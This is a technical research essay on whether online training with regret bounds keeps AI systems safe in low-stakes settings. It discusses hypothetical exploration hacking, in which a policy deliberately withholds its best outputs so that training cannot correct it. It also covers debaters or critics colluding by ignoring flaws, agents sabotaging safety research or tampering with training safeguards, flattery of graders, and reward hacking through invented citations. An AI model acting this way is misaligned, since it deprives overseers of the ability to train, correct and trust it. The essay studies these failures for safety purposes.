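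Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) study a similar problem in *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms*. In each round, a principal hires one of several agents, called arms, which earns a private reward and decides how much of it to pass on. In their example, one arm always earns 1 and the other 0.8, and the principal chooses between them with EXP3. If the arms compete, the better one passes on slightly more than 0.8 to win nearly all the rounds, and keeps about 0.2 per round. If neither passes on anything, the principal receives nothing, and EXP3 will probably choose them about equally often, so they keep an average of 0.5 and 0.4 per round, which is more than each would keep by competing.

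The principal's regret here is zero because neither arm ever passed on anything, so always choosing one of them would also have brought in nothing. Braverman and colleagues prove a more general result. For any algorithm with low regret against an adversary, there are reward distributions and an approximate equilibrium among the arms in which the principal's total income grows more slowly than the number of rounds. They conclude that "standard notions of regret guarantee little" when the arms are strategic. The theorem proves that this bad equilibrium exists, but not that the arms will reach it.

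Better mechanisms are possible when arms compete. Braverman and colleagues give one that earns the principal about as much per round as the second-best arm produces. Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet (2025), in *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting*, give another, with regret of at most order √(T log T) against the second-best arm. These mechanisms work because the principal can turn to other arms when one keeps too much of its reward. As Braverman and colleagues note, an arm that the principal always chooses has no reason to pass on any reward. Ordinary training of a single policy is closer to that case.

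*Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) points out that when experts are strategic, the learner's loss depends on what they recommend, while the baseline depends on the best recommendation they could have made. Unless something links the two, "one cannot hope to obtain small regret". Similarly, the assistant's loss depends on what it tries, while the baseline depends on what it could do.

Developers could fix the standard by defining "learnable" as whatever the policy could learn from good data, regardless of who wrote that data. M* would then count as learnable again, and the second assistant would have large regret. This would make the standard meaningful, but a regret bound against it would need the exploration assumption.

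### The price of withholding information

Christiano's definition of utility also leaves out part of the harm of withholding, because `U[t](y)` assumes that every decision after y is aligned. An aligned successor would already act well without learning anything from y. Two outputs with the same direct effects therefore have the same utility, even if only one of them would be useful for training.

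Suppose training could have used 100 decisions to teach an assistant to explain itself plainly, but the assistant gives vague explanations in all of them, losing 0.1ρ each time, where ρ is the stake per decision. By Christiano's measure, the loss from those 100 decisions is 10ρ. If the missed lesson makes each of the next million decisions 0.1ρ worse, the further loss is 100,000ρ. The telescoping sum includes this further loss but assigns it to the later decisions. The total regret is correct, and every single decision still has a low stake.

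A setting can satisfy the low-stakes condition even if withholding a few outputs during training causes a large loss. Training on `U[t](y)` also wouldn't reward the assistant for trying something informative, even if developers could compute that utility perfectly. Bandit algorithms don't usually reward exploration through the losses either, but their own rules make them explore.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) makes the missing premise explicit. It uses Christiano's low-stakes argument as part of a structured case that an AI research agent is safe to deploy. Its central claim is that training by debate can limit the proportion of misaligned outputs "as long as the model does not deliberately underperform during training". The case therefore requires an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model isn't forgoing substantial reward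 from strategies it hasn't tried.

They don't yet know how to get a robust guarantee, which they call a major gap. They set gradient hacking aside by assuming the system isn't extremely superhuman, and say their view that exploration hacking is the main threat to convergence is "mostly a hunch".

A good reward doesn't guarantee safety when the policy decides what to try. In debate, one system can win reward by exposing a flaw in another's argument. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* describes a debater that could find the decisive counterargument but avoids using it, so the debate reaches a wrong conclusion. This could happen even if every policy that maximises the reward is safe, because training may never reach one.

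### How reliably must the policy avoid the better action?

Exploration hacking is difficult because the policy must detect that it is in training, predict which behaviour training would reinforce, and almost always avoid that behaviour. In Jang and colleagues' more detailed breakdown, the policy must recognise that its scored outputs drive updates to its parameters, tend to reason strategically, reason well enough to find an effective plan, act on that plan consistently, and keep doing so as training changes the policy.

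Continued training makes part of this easier for the policy, because if developers may train on any of the system's decisions, the policy doesn't need to distinguish training from ordinary use. But it then has to hold back all the time, and it could fail to do so at any decision.

If each sample has an independent probability q of being a slip, the chance of at least one slip in n samples is

`1 − (1 − q)^n`

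If the policy slips on average once in a million samples, the chance of at least one slip is 0.1% after 1,000 samples, 63% after a million, and more than 99.9% after 8 million. To keep that chance below 5% over 8 million samples, the policy would have to slip less than once in about 160 million samples.

However, a single slip may change very little. Suppose training compares each of the assistant's explanations with the average score of its group of 16, using the step size of 0.1 from the earlier example. One plain explanation in a group then raises the odds of another by only about 0.6%. The following table covers a run of 500,000 groups, or 8 million samples.

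| Initial slip rate | Chance of at least one slip in the run | Groups needed before half the explanations are plain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 11,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | over 99.9% | 1.1 million |
| 1 in a million | over 99.9% | 11 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 8% | 1.1 billion |

An assistant that slips once in a million samples would be expected to slip about eight times during the run. Its slip rate would rise by only about 5%, and the run would have to be more than 20 times as long before half its explanations were plain. In this example, an assistant whose slip rate starts below about one in 47,000 should still give mostly vague explanations at the end of the run. This requirement is far less demanding than never slipping. With a step size ten times as large, the slip rate would have to start below about one in 470,000, so the threshold depends heavily on how strongly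 training responds to each success.

Redwood Research similarly argues that many countermeasures rely on the model making mistakes and on developers being able to exploit them. How well developers can do this depends on how much training can achieve with a few examples. Developers who notice one plain explanation could train on it repeatedly instead of waiting for hundreds more. Whether that would change the assistant's behaviour on other prompts depends on how the correction generalises.

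Redwood Research expects exploration hacking to be hardest to prevent on tasks where the model knows which actions it wants to avoid. If it doesn't know which actions would score well, it may take one by accident. High-scoring actions are also harder to avoid when they resemble low-scoring ones, because random variation can turn one into the other, and reinforcing a mediocre action may make a similar but better one more likely.

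Accidental and strategic failures of exploration tend to affect different outputs. Ordinary training has the most trouble finding outputs that need unusual skill, while a strategic policy could most easily avoid outputs it already produces easily, such as admitting a mistake or explaining a plan plainly. Good coverage of these simple outputs before training doesn't help if the policy stops producing them when training begins.

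In tests by Jang and colleagues, models built to resist reinforcement learning could do so. Current frontier models could reason about holding back when given enough information about their training, but according to the lay summary of *Exploration Hacking*, they "do not pursue it on their own". The result for the purpose-built models shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always overcome such resistance once it exists, but not how likely ordinary training is to produce it.

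## Can the policy also influence which situations it is trained on?

A policy that tries every action still affects its own training data, because its decisions help determine which situations it meets next. The derivation accounts for this with two premises that are harder to satisfy than they look. The first is that developers train the system on the situations it actually meets, or on a fair sample of them. The second is that they score each output by its full utility `U[t](y)`, which includes its later effects.

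### External regret and policy regret

The standard definition of regret, called external regret, gives the comparator the same inputs as the learner. This makes sense when the learner can't affect the inputs, as in weather forecasting. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) points out that external regret loses much of its meaning when the inputs react to the learner. The comparator then makes different choices but still receives the inputs produced by the learner's choices, which is impossible. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also finds no natural interpretation for external regret in this case.

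Arora and colleagues propose policy regret instead, which compares the learner with what the comparator would have achieved on the inputs that the comparator itself would have caused. Let the loss `f[t]` at round t depend on all the actions so far, `x[1]` to `x[t]`, and let the comparator always take action y. Then

`external regret = Σ f[t](x[1], …, x[t]) − Σ f[t](x[1], …, x[t−1], y)`

`policy regret = Σ f[t](x[1], …, x[t]) − Σ f[t](y, …, y)`

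External regret and policy regret can differ enormously. Suppose a player chooses between A and B for a million rounds, and only the first choice matters. The player loses nothing in the first round, then loses 1 point in every later round if the first choice was A, or nothing if it was B. A player who starts with A has zero external regret, because switching to B in a later round would not have helped, but a policy regret of 999,999.

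Arora and colleagues use a lock-in of this kind to prove that no algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. An adversary can always attach the penalty to the action the player is most likely to take first. With two actions, the player takes that action first with probability at least one half, so the expected policy regret is at least about 500,000.

A learner can even achieve low external regret by behaving badly. If taking some action makes every option lose 1 point in the next round, a learner that keeps repeating this action loses a point in nearly every round, but so does every alternative it is compared with. Arora and colleagues remark that such an algorithm is only learning to make those alternatives look bad.

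A permanent lock-in requires that past actions can affect the loss indefinitely. If the loss depends only on the current action and the previous m, the learner can repeat each action for a block of rounds and treat the block's average loss as a single score. After the first m rounds of a block, earlier blocks no longer affect the loss, so the remaining rounds show the loss the action would incur if the learner always took it. With this change, the policy regret of EXP3 over T rounds grows only as T^(2/3). For two actions, a million rounds and m = 1, the main term of the bound is about 43,000, or 4% of the greatest possible loss, and the blocks are about 47 rounds long. If m is 50, these blocks are too short and the theorem gives no guarantee.

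Developers can sometimes shorten an environment's memory. In the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch, a research agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out a paper. The developers then reset the datacentre, which limits how many actions the agent can coordinate. The agent's papers still affect what the developers ask next, so the reset removes only part of the agent's influence on later situations.

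### What must the reward include?

Christiano's regret is a form of policy regret. It compares the actual system with an aligned model M* that makes every decision from the start and receives whatever inputs those decisions would have caused. The gradient descent theorem bounds only external regret, which compares outputs in the situations that the actual system has reached. The telescoping sum connects the two kinds of regret because `U[t](y)` includes the later effects of the output `y`.

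In the lock-in example, `U[1](A)` is 999,999 points below `U[1](B)`, and the later choices are all tied. External regret measured with these utilities is therefore 999,999, the same as the policy regret. The utilities assign the loss to the decision that caused it. The stake per decision, ρ, is also 999,999, so the low-stakes premise excludes the example. When ρ is small, no single lock-in can cause a loss greater than ρ if aligned decisions follow it.

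Many small lock-ins can still add up to a large loss if the reward leaves them out. Suppose a shop's assistant can answer customers curtly or politely. Both replies solve the customer's problem and earn the same immediate reward, but each curt reply costs the shop £5 in future orders, even if every later reply is polite. After 10,000 curt replies, the shop has lost £50,000, but external regret measured by the immediate reward is zero. If ρ is £5, feedback is immediate and the omitted constant is 1, Christiano's bound would allow a loss of only £500. Training could meet that bound only if the reward for each curt reply were reduced by £5.

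The reward has to include this loss before anyone observes it. Feedback must reach training within k decisions, where k is the latency, but it may take months to notice that a customer has left. The people or models that assign the scores therefore have to predict the later effects, assuming that an aligned system makes the later decisions.

An output can also affect the judgement of the person who scores it. In *Online guarantees and AI control*, Christiano distinguishes two guarantees for such cases. Under the first, the payoffs are treated as fixed, and the system should choose the output that scores best. Under the second, the payoffs can depend on the output, so the system predicts how it would be scored after each possible choice. If flattery puts an operator in a good mood and so raises every score by 0.2, that increase is a reason to flatter only under the second guarantee.

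| Reply | Score in the operator's usual mood | Score after flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.8 |

With fixed payoffs, the comparison stays within one column, and the plain reply is better by 0.1 in either mood. With payoffs that react, the flattering reply is better, earning 0.8 compared with 0.7 for the plain one. Christiano writes that guarantees with fixed payoffs are typically easier to obtain and seem more useful for controlling AI. The example suggests one reason, since these guarantees give a system no credit for changing its judge.

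Both guarantees keep the sequence of inputs fixed, so neither covers how today's reply affects tomorrow's requests. A reward that stands in for `U[t](y)` has to include that effect and measure it by standards the reply hasn't changed. Ratings from the customers who received the replies wouldn't meet this requirement if flattery raises them. A separate grader who reads both replies would come closer, but would still have to predict the lost orders.

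### Situations the policy never meets

Training corrects behaviour only in the situations it covers. Research on imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert, has measured how much this can harm performance. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, records the expert and uses supervised learning to train the policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. Once the policy acts by itself, a mistake can take it into a situation the expert never encountered, where it has no training and may make more mistakes.

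*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states that if the policy makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations that the expert meets, its extra cost over a task of T steps can be as high as order T²ε. The following table shows the expected number of mistakes for an error rate of 0.1%, first if the policy recovers immediately and then if its first mistake makes every later step a mistake too.

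| Steps in the task (T) | Policy recovers immediately | Policy never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

Ross and colleagues saw this problem in the game Super Mario Bros. Their expert always jumped over obstacles from a distance, but the policy that copied it often ended up pressed against an obstacle and got stuck there. Because the expert never got stuck, its recordings contained no example of how to get free, and adding more of them didn't help.

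The proposed remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The developers let the current policy act, ask the expert what it would have done in each situation the policy reached, add the answers to the data and retrain on everything collected so far. In a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, policies trained on the expert's laps kept falling off, no matter how many laps they trained on. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap per round, the policy never fell off.

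The guarantee for such a policy is

`extra cost ≤ uTε`

where ε is now the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches. The factor u is the most that one departure from the expert's choice can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove this by handing control from the expert to the policy one step at a time, which is also how Christiano splits up regret, and u has the same role as ρ. For a task of 1,000 steps with an error rate of 0.1% and u equal to 5, the extra cost is at most 5, while the bound T²ε is 1,000. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

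DAgger needs an expert who can say what to do in any situation the policy gets into. Its analysis also assumes strongly convex losses, a policy class that contains a good imitation of the expert across all the collected situations, and roughly uT rounds of training. Developers who train a system on its own deployment data collect the right situations, but they have a score for what the system did rather than an expert's answer about what it should have done, so the system still has to try the better action itself.

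Copying needn't be as fragile as the T² bound suggests. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which developers also use to pretrain language models. They showed that the shortfall grows at most in proportion to the length of the task if the expert is deterministic, the policy uses the same parameters at every step, and some setting of these parameters reproduces the expert. Without further assumptions, no method that consults the expert during training can do better than this.

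Their proof measures error over whole tasks instead of single steps. Until the policy first departs from the expert, the two have visited the same situations, so the chance of a departure during the task is the same whichever is in control. If this chance is 1% and a task is worth at most 1,000 points, the policy loses at most 10 points on average, even if it fails completely after departing. With more demonstrations, this chance falls at a rate that doesn't depend on the length of the task. The T² bound is still correct for a given error rate per step, but training with the logarithmic loss also limits the chance of any departure.

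This result weakens the general case for collecting data online, but it doesn't replace online training in the low-stakes argument. It assumes that the policy acts in the same environment as the expert did, whereas Christiano wants to allow inputs that drift after deployment. He also has no recordings of an aligned model to copy. Foster and colleagues also show that if the expert's choices are partly random, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the task's length.

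A policy under online training may also avoid some situations. Suppose the shop's assistant passes every refund dispute to a human colleague. Training then never improves how the assistant would handle one. While the colleague is there, the only loss comes from passing disputes on, and `U[t](y)` includes that loss for each decision to do so. If the colleague leaves, the assistant has to handle disputes without having been trained on them, but low stakes limit the damage before the first retraining, as they did for the tax assistant.

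But low stakes don't stop the assistant from avoiding disputes. If the assistant would soon learn to handle them better than the colleague does, training can reveal this only if the assistant sometimes keeps a dispute instead of passing it on.

### Grading a random sample

Even when the policy encounters every relevant situation, developers may not be able to grade every decision. If they grade each one with probability q, they can apply importance weighting to decisions instead of actions, dividing the gradient from each graded decision by q and counting zero for the rest. The estimate remains unbiased, but its average square grows by a factor of 1/q, so the regret bound DG√T becomes DG√(T/q). The following table shows the effect with D and G set to 1.

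| Share of decisions graded (q) | Regret bound after a million decisions | Decisions until the bound falls to 1% per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 3,200 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 0.1% | 32,000 | 10 million |

In every row, the system reaches the 1% level after 10,000 graded decisions. Grading a smaller share therefore spreads the same amount of grading over more decisions, and the system makes more mistakes before it reaches that level.

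Fewer grades can be enough when the losses vary little. *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (2019) gives a regret bound of order √(QT ln K/n) for a learner that sees the losses of all K options in at most n of T rounds. Q measures how much the losses vary in total. In the earlier example with two actions and full scores on 1% of a million rounds, the bound falls from about 8,300 to about 830 if Q is 10,000.

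Random grading also keeps the training data representative as inputs change. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* proposes that developers choose which decisions to label at random, after the system has made them. If the system can't predict the choice, the decisions it trains on can't differ noticeably from the rest, so good behaviour on the first group implies good behaviour on the second. According to the essay, this is more than most applications need, but it is valuable because it takes relatively few resources and would still work in extreme cases.

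Developers can grade some types of decision more often than others. They could grade 10% of refunds and 1% of routine questions, for instance, and divide each gradient by the probability that the decision was graded. But if they never grade a particular type, no weighting can make up for the missing data.

The guarantee holds only if the system's behaviour doesn't depend on whether developers will grade the decision. Let a be the average shortfall on graded decisions and b the average shortfall on ungraded ones. The grades measure a, while the true average is qa + (1 − q)b, so they understate the shortfall by

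`(1 − q)(b − a)`

If a is zero, b is 0.1ρ and developers grade 1% of decisions, the measured shortfall is zero and the true one is 0.099ρ per decision. Over a million decisions, the true shortfall adds up to 99,000ρ, about ten times what the bound for 1% grading would allow with immediate feedback and a constant of 1. A more accurate reward wouldn't reduce the gap between the measured and true shortfalls, because the grades for the sampled decisions are already correct.

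Grading every output would remove the gap, since 1 − q would be zero. Buhl and colleagues plan to evaluate every answer and action during deployment and retrain the system every k steps. A simulated human judge decides the debate about each output, so people don't have to read them all.

### When the reward is learned

A simulated judge, like the reward model that chatbot developers use, is a trained model. Its accuracy depends on the outputs and situations in its training data, and the policy can move away from these as it learns.

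*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a 2025 conference paper, proves that a sufficiently low expected error in the reward model guarantees low regret, even in the worst case. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions for which the reward model is that accurate and a policy trained on it can still have high regret. The paper calls this an error-regret mismatch and attributes it mainly to the distribution shift that occurs as training changes the policy.

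Suppose an assistant can answer a legal question carefully, which has a true value of 0.8, or with invented citations, which has a true value of 0. The reward model scores careful answers correctly but gives answers with invented citations a 1. If one in a thousand answers in its data has invented citations, its average error on that data is only 0.001. But a policy that maximises this reward will invent citations every time and lose 0.8 in true value per question.

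In this example, the failure requires the reward model to overrate the invented citations by more than 0.8, and they make up a thousandth of the data, so an average error below 0.0008 would rule it out. If they made up a millionth, the error would have to be below 0.0000008. So a low enough error guarantees a good policy for any given data set of this kind, but no single threshold works for all of them.

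Developers often try to prevent such failures by penalising the policy for moving far from its starting point, but the paper shows that similar problems persist. In the example, a common form of the penalty multiplies the starting odds of the invented citations by e raised to the difference in reward divided by the penalty's weight. With a difference of 0.2 and a weight of 0.02, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so a policy that started with a 0.1% chance of inventing citations ends with a 96% chance. A weight of 0.1 would keep the chance below 1%, but it would also hold back real improvements of the same size.

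Continued training gives developers another remedy. The invented citations soon dominate the policy's outputs, so developers can correct the reward model's error by collecting new human judgements on these outputs and retraining the reward model. The delay before they do so counts towards the latency k, because feedback from the old reward model only reinforces the mistake. Retraining would not correct errors that the human judges share.

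Buhl and colleagues include such remaining errors in a version of Christiano's bound. If the system still makes mistakes in a share ε′ of cases when it plays the debate game about as well as possible, they suggest that the bound could become

`O(ρk√T + ρε′T)`

With immediate feedback, constants of 1 and an ε′ of 0.1%, both terms equal 1,000ρ after a million decisions. After a hundred million, the first is 10,000ρ and the second is 100,000ρ.

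## Which harms stay bounded, and which do not?

A policy that never tries its best output can lose 0.1ρ at every decision without leaving anyone worse off than before. A customer misses some help when an assistant declines a tax question, but may be fined if it answers wrongly. Regret adds these losses together, although a lack of exploration affects them very differently.

### Harm and missed benefit

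For many decisions, developers can name a default action, a safe output that they specify in advance, such as declining or asking a person. Regret then has two parts. If `d[t]` is the default at step t, `y[t]` the output that the system chose and `y*[t]` the best output, the parts are

`harm = U[t](d[t]) − U[t](y[t])`

`missed benefit = U[t](y*[t]) − U[t](d[t])`

Adding the harm and the missed benefit cancels the default's utility and leaves the regret of the decision. The missed benefit does not depend on the policy. If a policy does better than the default, its harm is negative and offsets the missed benefit.

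Suppose a harmful output is worth −0.5ρ, the default 0 and the best output +0.1ρ. Over a million decisions, the totals are as follows.

| What the policy does | Harm | Missed benefit | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the harmful output | 500,000ρ | 100,000ρ | 600,000ρ |
| Learns the default from inserted examples, never tries the best output | about 2,000ρ | 100,000ρ | about 102,000ρ |
| Always gives the default | 0 | 100,000ρ | 100,000ρ |
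| Always gives the best output | −100,000ρ | 100,000ρ | 0 |

The policy that learns the default starts with a one-in-a-million chance of giving it and otherwise gives the harmful output. Its developers train it on groups of 16 outputs, 15 from the policy and one default that they write themselves. While the policy's 15 outputs are all harmful, the group's average is about −0.47ρ, so the default scores about 0.47ρ above average and each harmful output about 0.03ρ below it. If ρ is one point of reward and the step size is 0.1, as in the earlier examples, the default's probability reaches one half after about 3,900 groups, compared with about 21 million without the inserted default. If developers update the policy once per decision, the harm over a million decisions is about 2,000ρ.

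The policy can't prevent this by withholding outputs, because it doesn't write the inserted examples. A real neural network might still respond to them less reliably than this two-action policy. Developers could add a switch outside the policy that chooses between the policy's output and the default at each decision. If the reward scores both, the switch has full feedback on two options, so it can use exponential weights. The standard bound limits the expected harm to about 1,200ρ over a million decisions, whatever the policy proposes. If the policy always proposes the harmful output and the switch starts with equal weights, the harm is about 590ρ.

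Neither method reduces the missed benefit if the policy never produces the best output. The switch can only choose between the default and whatever the policy proposes. After a hundred million decisions, the bound on harm has risen to about 12,000ρ and the missed benefit to 10,000,000ρ.

Christiano's bound fails in this case, but we still have a weaker guarantee that the system does little more harm than the default would. For a service that people can do without, this may be enough for safety, provided that the reward ranks harmful outputs below the default and the default is actually safe.

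Some defaults are safe when used once but not when used a million times. Declining one message loses little by Christiano's measure, because `U[t](y)` is calculated as if an aligned assistant will answer the next one. If the assistant declines every message, the customer never gets a reply. This can seriously harm a patient who asks whether a symptom is urgent and has nobody else to ask, even though the harm is counted as missed benefit.

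Asking for help can be a better default than declining, because the answer may show the system what to do. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) presents an algorithm that can consult a mentor and transfer what it learns between similar states. Under standard online learning assumptions, both its regret and its number of questions grow more slowly than the length of the run, even when some mistakes are irreversible. The mentor supplies information that the agent lacks, so the missed benefit doesn't have to grow in proportion to time. But the guarantee applies only to an agent that follows this algorithm, so it doesn't cover a policy that avoids learning from the answers.

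### When doing nothing is harmful

A default stops being safe when other people or systems rely on the policy to do its best. Suppose an AI critic checks a research assistant's answers for flaws, and the assistant's reward depends on the critic's reports. The critic's obvious default is to report nothing, which amounts to approving the answer even when it is flawed.

The following table shows the assistant's scores, in units of ρ, when only the critic could have pointed out the flaw.

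| The assistant's output | True value | Score if the critic reports flaws | Score if the critic reports nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed answer | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sound answer | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

If the critic never reports a flaw, flawed answers score as well as sound ones and better than "I don't know". Inserting "I don't know" into the training data no longer helps, because training now makes that response less likely. The switch also fails, since it relies on the same scores. An assistant that gives a flawed answer every time has zero measured regret, but it loses 0.6ρ per decision compared with giving sound answers, or 600,000ρ over a million decisions.

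The critic's failure to explore has therefore made the assistant's reward wrong. The derivation treats an accurate reward and sufficient exploration as separate premises, but when one trained system helps to score another, the accuracy of the reward is limited by how well the scoring system has explored. The harm to the assistant's users therefore isn't bounded, even if the assistant explores perfectly.

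Debate has the same weakness, since each debater's job is to expose flaws in the other's arguments. In the simplest form of debate, one side wins and the other loses, so their average reward is always one half. Developers who watch only this average can't tell whether both debaters are searching hard for flaws or neither is.

Marie_DB, who worked on the debate safety case described below, writes in an online reply to a reader that a debater that colludes by ignoring a flaw gives up the reward it could have earned by pointing it out. Evidence that neither debater could gain much from untried strategies would therefore also be evidence against this kind of collusion. She adds that the safety case barely covers collusion between the debaters and the judge model. She expects the judge to be much less capable than the debaters, and so perhaps unable to manipulate its own exploration.

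Safety research is another task where a policy can do harm by holding back. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), describe handing more and more alignment research to AI agents as a leading proposal for aligning superintelligent AI. They argue that even agents that don't intend sabotage could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments. Many research tasks lack clear criteria for success, and people's judgement of the results is systematically flawed, so errors go undetected. Bowkis and colleagues also warn that an assessment can be wrong even when every piece of evidence in it is right, if researchers misjudge how the pieces are correlated.

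An agent that withheld its best work would make these problems worse. Suppose it knows that a safety test misses a certain kind of dangerous model but leaves this out of its report. Every sentence in the report may be true, and developers may still release a dangerous model because of the omission.

Withheld performance is easier to notice when developers can measure progress. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tests AI systems on ten alignment failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure. Its human baseline comes from 28 people with at least a year of technical AI safety experience, each of whom had written a paper on the relevant failure. If an agent did far worse than such people on a task it should be able to do, developers would have reason to investigate. But according to the paper, stronger researchers might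 beat this baseline, so an agent could match it and still be holding back. The results also may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

*Can we safely automate alignment research* is more optimistic about empirical alignment research, which it compares to normal science, where people have a good record of judging results. It also raises the possibility that very fast AI progress would leave developers too little time for alignment research. In that case, an agent that contributes nothing isn't harmless, because other AI systems become more dangerous while its developers wait.

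### The debate safety case

The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues shows what happens to the low-stakes argument when the reward itself depends on exploration. Its developers use debate to train the research agent in the offline datacentre, and the case rests on four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither debater could gain much by changing its policy.
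2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a share ε′ of cases.
3. Online training during deployment keeps the error rate below a somewhat higher limit, ε.
4. At an error rate of ε, the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Three of the claims roughly match Christiano's premises: the one about mistakes in equilibrium matches a good reward, the one about online training matches continued training, and the one about unacceptable outcomes matches low stakes. His derivation also implicitly assumes that the system has found the good strategies, which is covered here by the claim that training has reached equilibrium.

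Developers could support the equilibrium claim by observing that further training brings diminishing gains and checking that the outputs look reasonable. But a debater that holds back its best counterarguments could pass both tests, so developers also need an exploration guarantee. The speaker in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk on this approach, says that showing the model converges is essentially a matter of blocking exploration hacking.

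A cooperative policy may also fail to reach an equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues note that an equilibrium is quick to compute for a related class of games, in which a table can list every strategy. Debate between language models isn't such a game, and turning what a model knows from experience into a step-by-step argument might take an enormous number of steps.

If training hasn't reached equilibrium, the limit of ε′ doesn't apply, because it describes only how debaters behave in equilibrium. Online training can then hold the system at a stable error rate that is far too high. The argument that the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome also lacks a premise, because it relies on a figure for the error rate.

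Even when all four claims hold, the remaining errors make the suggested bound, `O(ρk√T + ρε′T)`, grow in proportion to time. With an ε′ of 0.01 and a million decisions, their part of it is

`ρ × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000ρ`

With immediate feedback and constants of 1, the part due to learning is 1,000ρ. The two parts are equal after 10,000 decisions, and from then on the part due to remaining errors is larger. However long training continues, the bound never falls below 0.01ρ per decision. If a debater's missing counterarguments raised the error rate to 10%, the loss from remaining errors could reach 100,000ρ over the million decisions. That is as much as the missed benefit in the earlier example, but this loss could consist of harmful errors.

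### How many bad actions does it take?

Buhl and colleagues treat each remaining error as if a skilled adversary had chosen it to do as much damage as possible, because the agent might behave badly exactly where debate can't detect it. Safety then depends on Z, the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. For research sabotage, a bad action might be faking data, setting up a misleading experiment or leaving a bug in the code.

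Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, and each action independently has the same probability of being bad. The table below shows the probability that the agent reaches Z bad actions, for Z = 1 and Z = 30.

| Error rate | Chance of at least 1 bad action | Chance of at least 30 bad actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 63% | almost zero |
| 1% | over 99.9% | about 1 in 5 million |
| 2% | over 99.9% | 2% |
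| 3% | over 99.9% | 53% |

When sabotage takes 30 bad actions, an error rate of 1% looks very safe and an error rate of 3% looks hopeless. A modest failure of exploration could raise the rate from 1% to 3%. When a single bad action is enough, even an error rate of 0.1% is far too high, so the safety case works only in low-stakes settings.

A strategic agent's errors may also be correlated, so they could all fall in a few runs. Over 1,000 runs of 1,000 actions each, an average error rate of 1% allows 10,000 bad actions, enough to fill ten whole runs. Developers therefore need to limit the error rate within each run as well as the average over many runs.

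The safety case adds a check on the final paper. Developers train a checker, a version of the model that debates whether the paper contains false claims, and they use the paper only if it passes all n debates. If each debate independently misses a serious flaw 10% of the time, five debates will all miss it in one of every 100,000 such cases. But if the checker has learned never to raise a certain objection, all five debates will miss the flaw that objection would expose, and repeating the debate doesn't help. Buhl and colleagues therefore require an exploration guarantee for the checker as well.

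Z can also change over time. Online training may make the agent more capable, so it needs fewer bad actions to sabotage the research. The agent might interfere with the resets that keep its runs separate. Separate copies might coordinate without communicating, since they come from the same model and may reason the same way. Subtly misleading statements, none strictly false, could have a large effect over a long period.

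Replying to a sceptical reader, Marie_DB agrees that the low-stakes claim is the weakest part of the case. She is particularly concerned that the planned safeguards might not stay in place, because the system could tamper with the online training or persuade people to drop the safeguards. Still, she thinks there may be a period when other precautions can handle these problems and debate is important for catching subtler sabotage. The paper's overall verdict is that the argument is "not strong with current techniques".

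### What an average leaves open

A regret bound can limit how many mistakes a system makes, but those mistakes can still be on the questions people care about most.

In *Online guarantees and AI control*, Christiano describes a predictor that is at least as good overall as any strategy a human could carry out, and far better than humans at predicting some trivial detail. Each time it predicts the detail well, it gains a "point". When people rely on it for an important decision, it uses up a point and makes a completely wrong prediction. If there are more trivial details than important questions, it can get every important question wrong and still meet the guarantee.

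For example, suppose there are 10,000 trivial details, each of which a human has a 50% chance of guessing correctly, and 1,000 important questions, which a human would answer correctly. Each correct prediction earns one point.

| Who predicts | Trivial details | Important questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Predictor | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Predictor, with a human answering the important questions | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 |

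Compared with the human, the predictor has a regret of minus 4,000. Christiano calls its behaviour very unnatural and suggests ruling it out with a more demanding comparator. The predictor would have to do almost as well as simple modifications of itself, including one that uses human judgement for important decisions. Its regret against that modification is 1,000. Christiano still finds this approach "unsatisfying".

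The low-stakes argument already includes part of this remedy. Its comparator M* is about as capable as the actual system, so it would predict the trivial details equally well, and predicting them would give the predictor no advantage over M*. Measuring utility instead of counting correct answers also helps, because important questions then count for more than trivial ones. But training still has to reach M*, and it won't if the predictor never tries to answer the important questions correctly.

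Here developers can supply human judgement as a default. A single switch that chose between the predictor and the human by counting correct answers wouldn't solve the problem. The predictor gets more answers right overall, so the switch would learn to use it for every question. A separate switch for the important questions would learn to use the human's answers, but only if developers identify those questions in advance and the questions come up often enough for the switch to learn.

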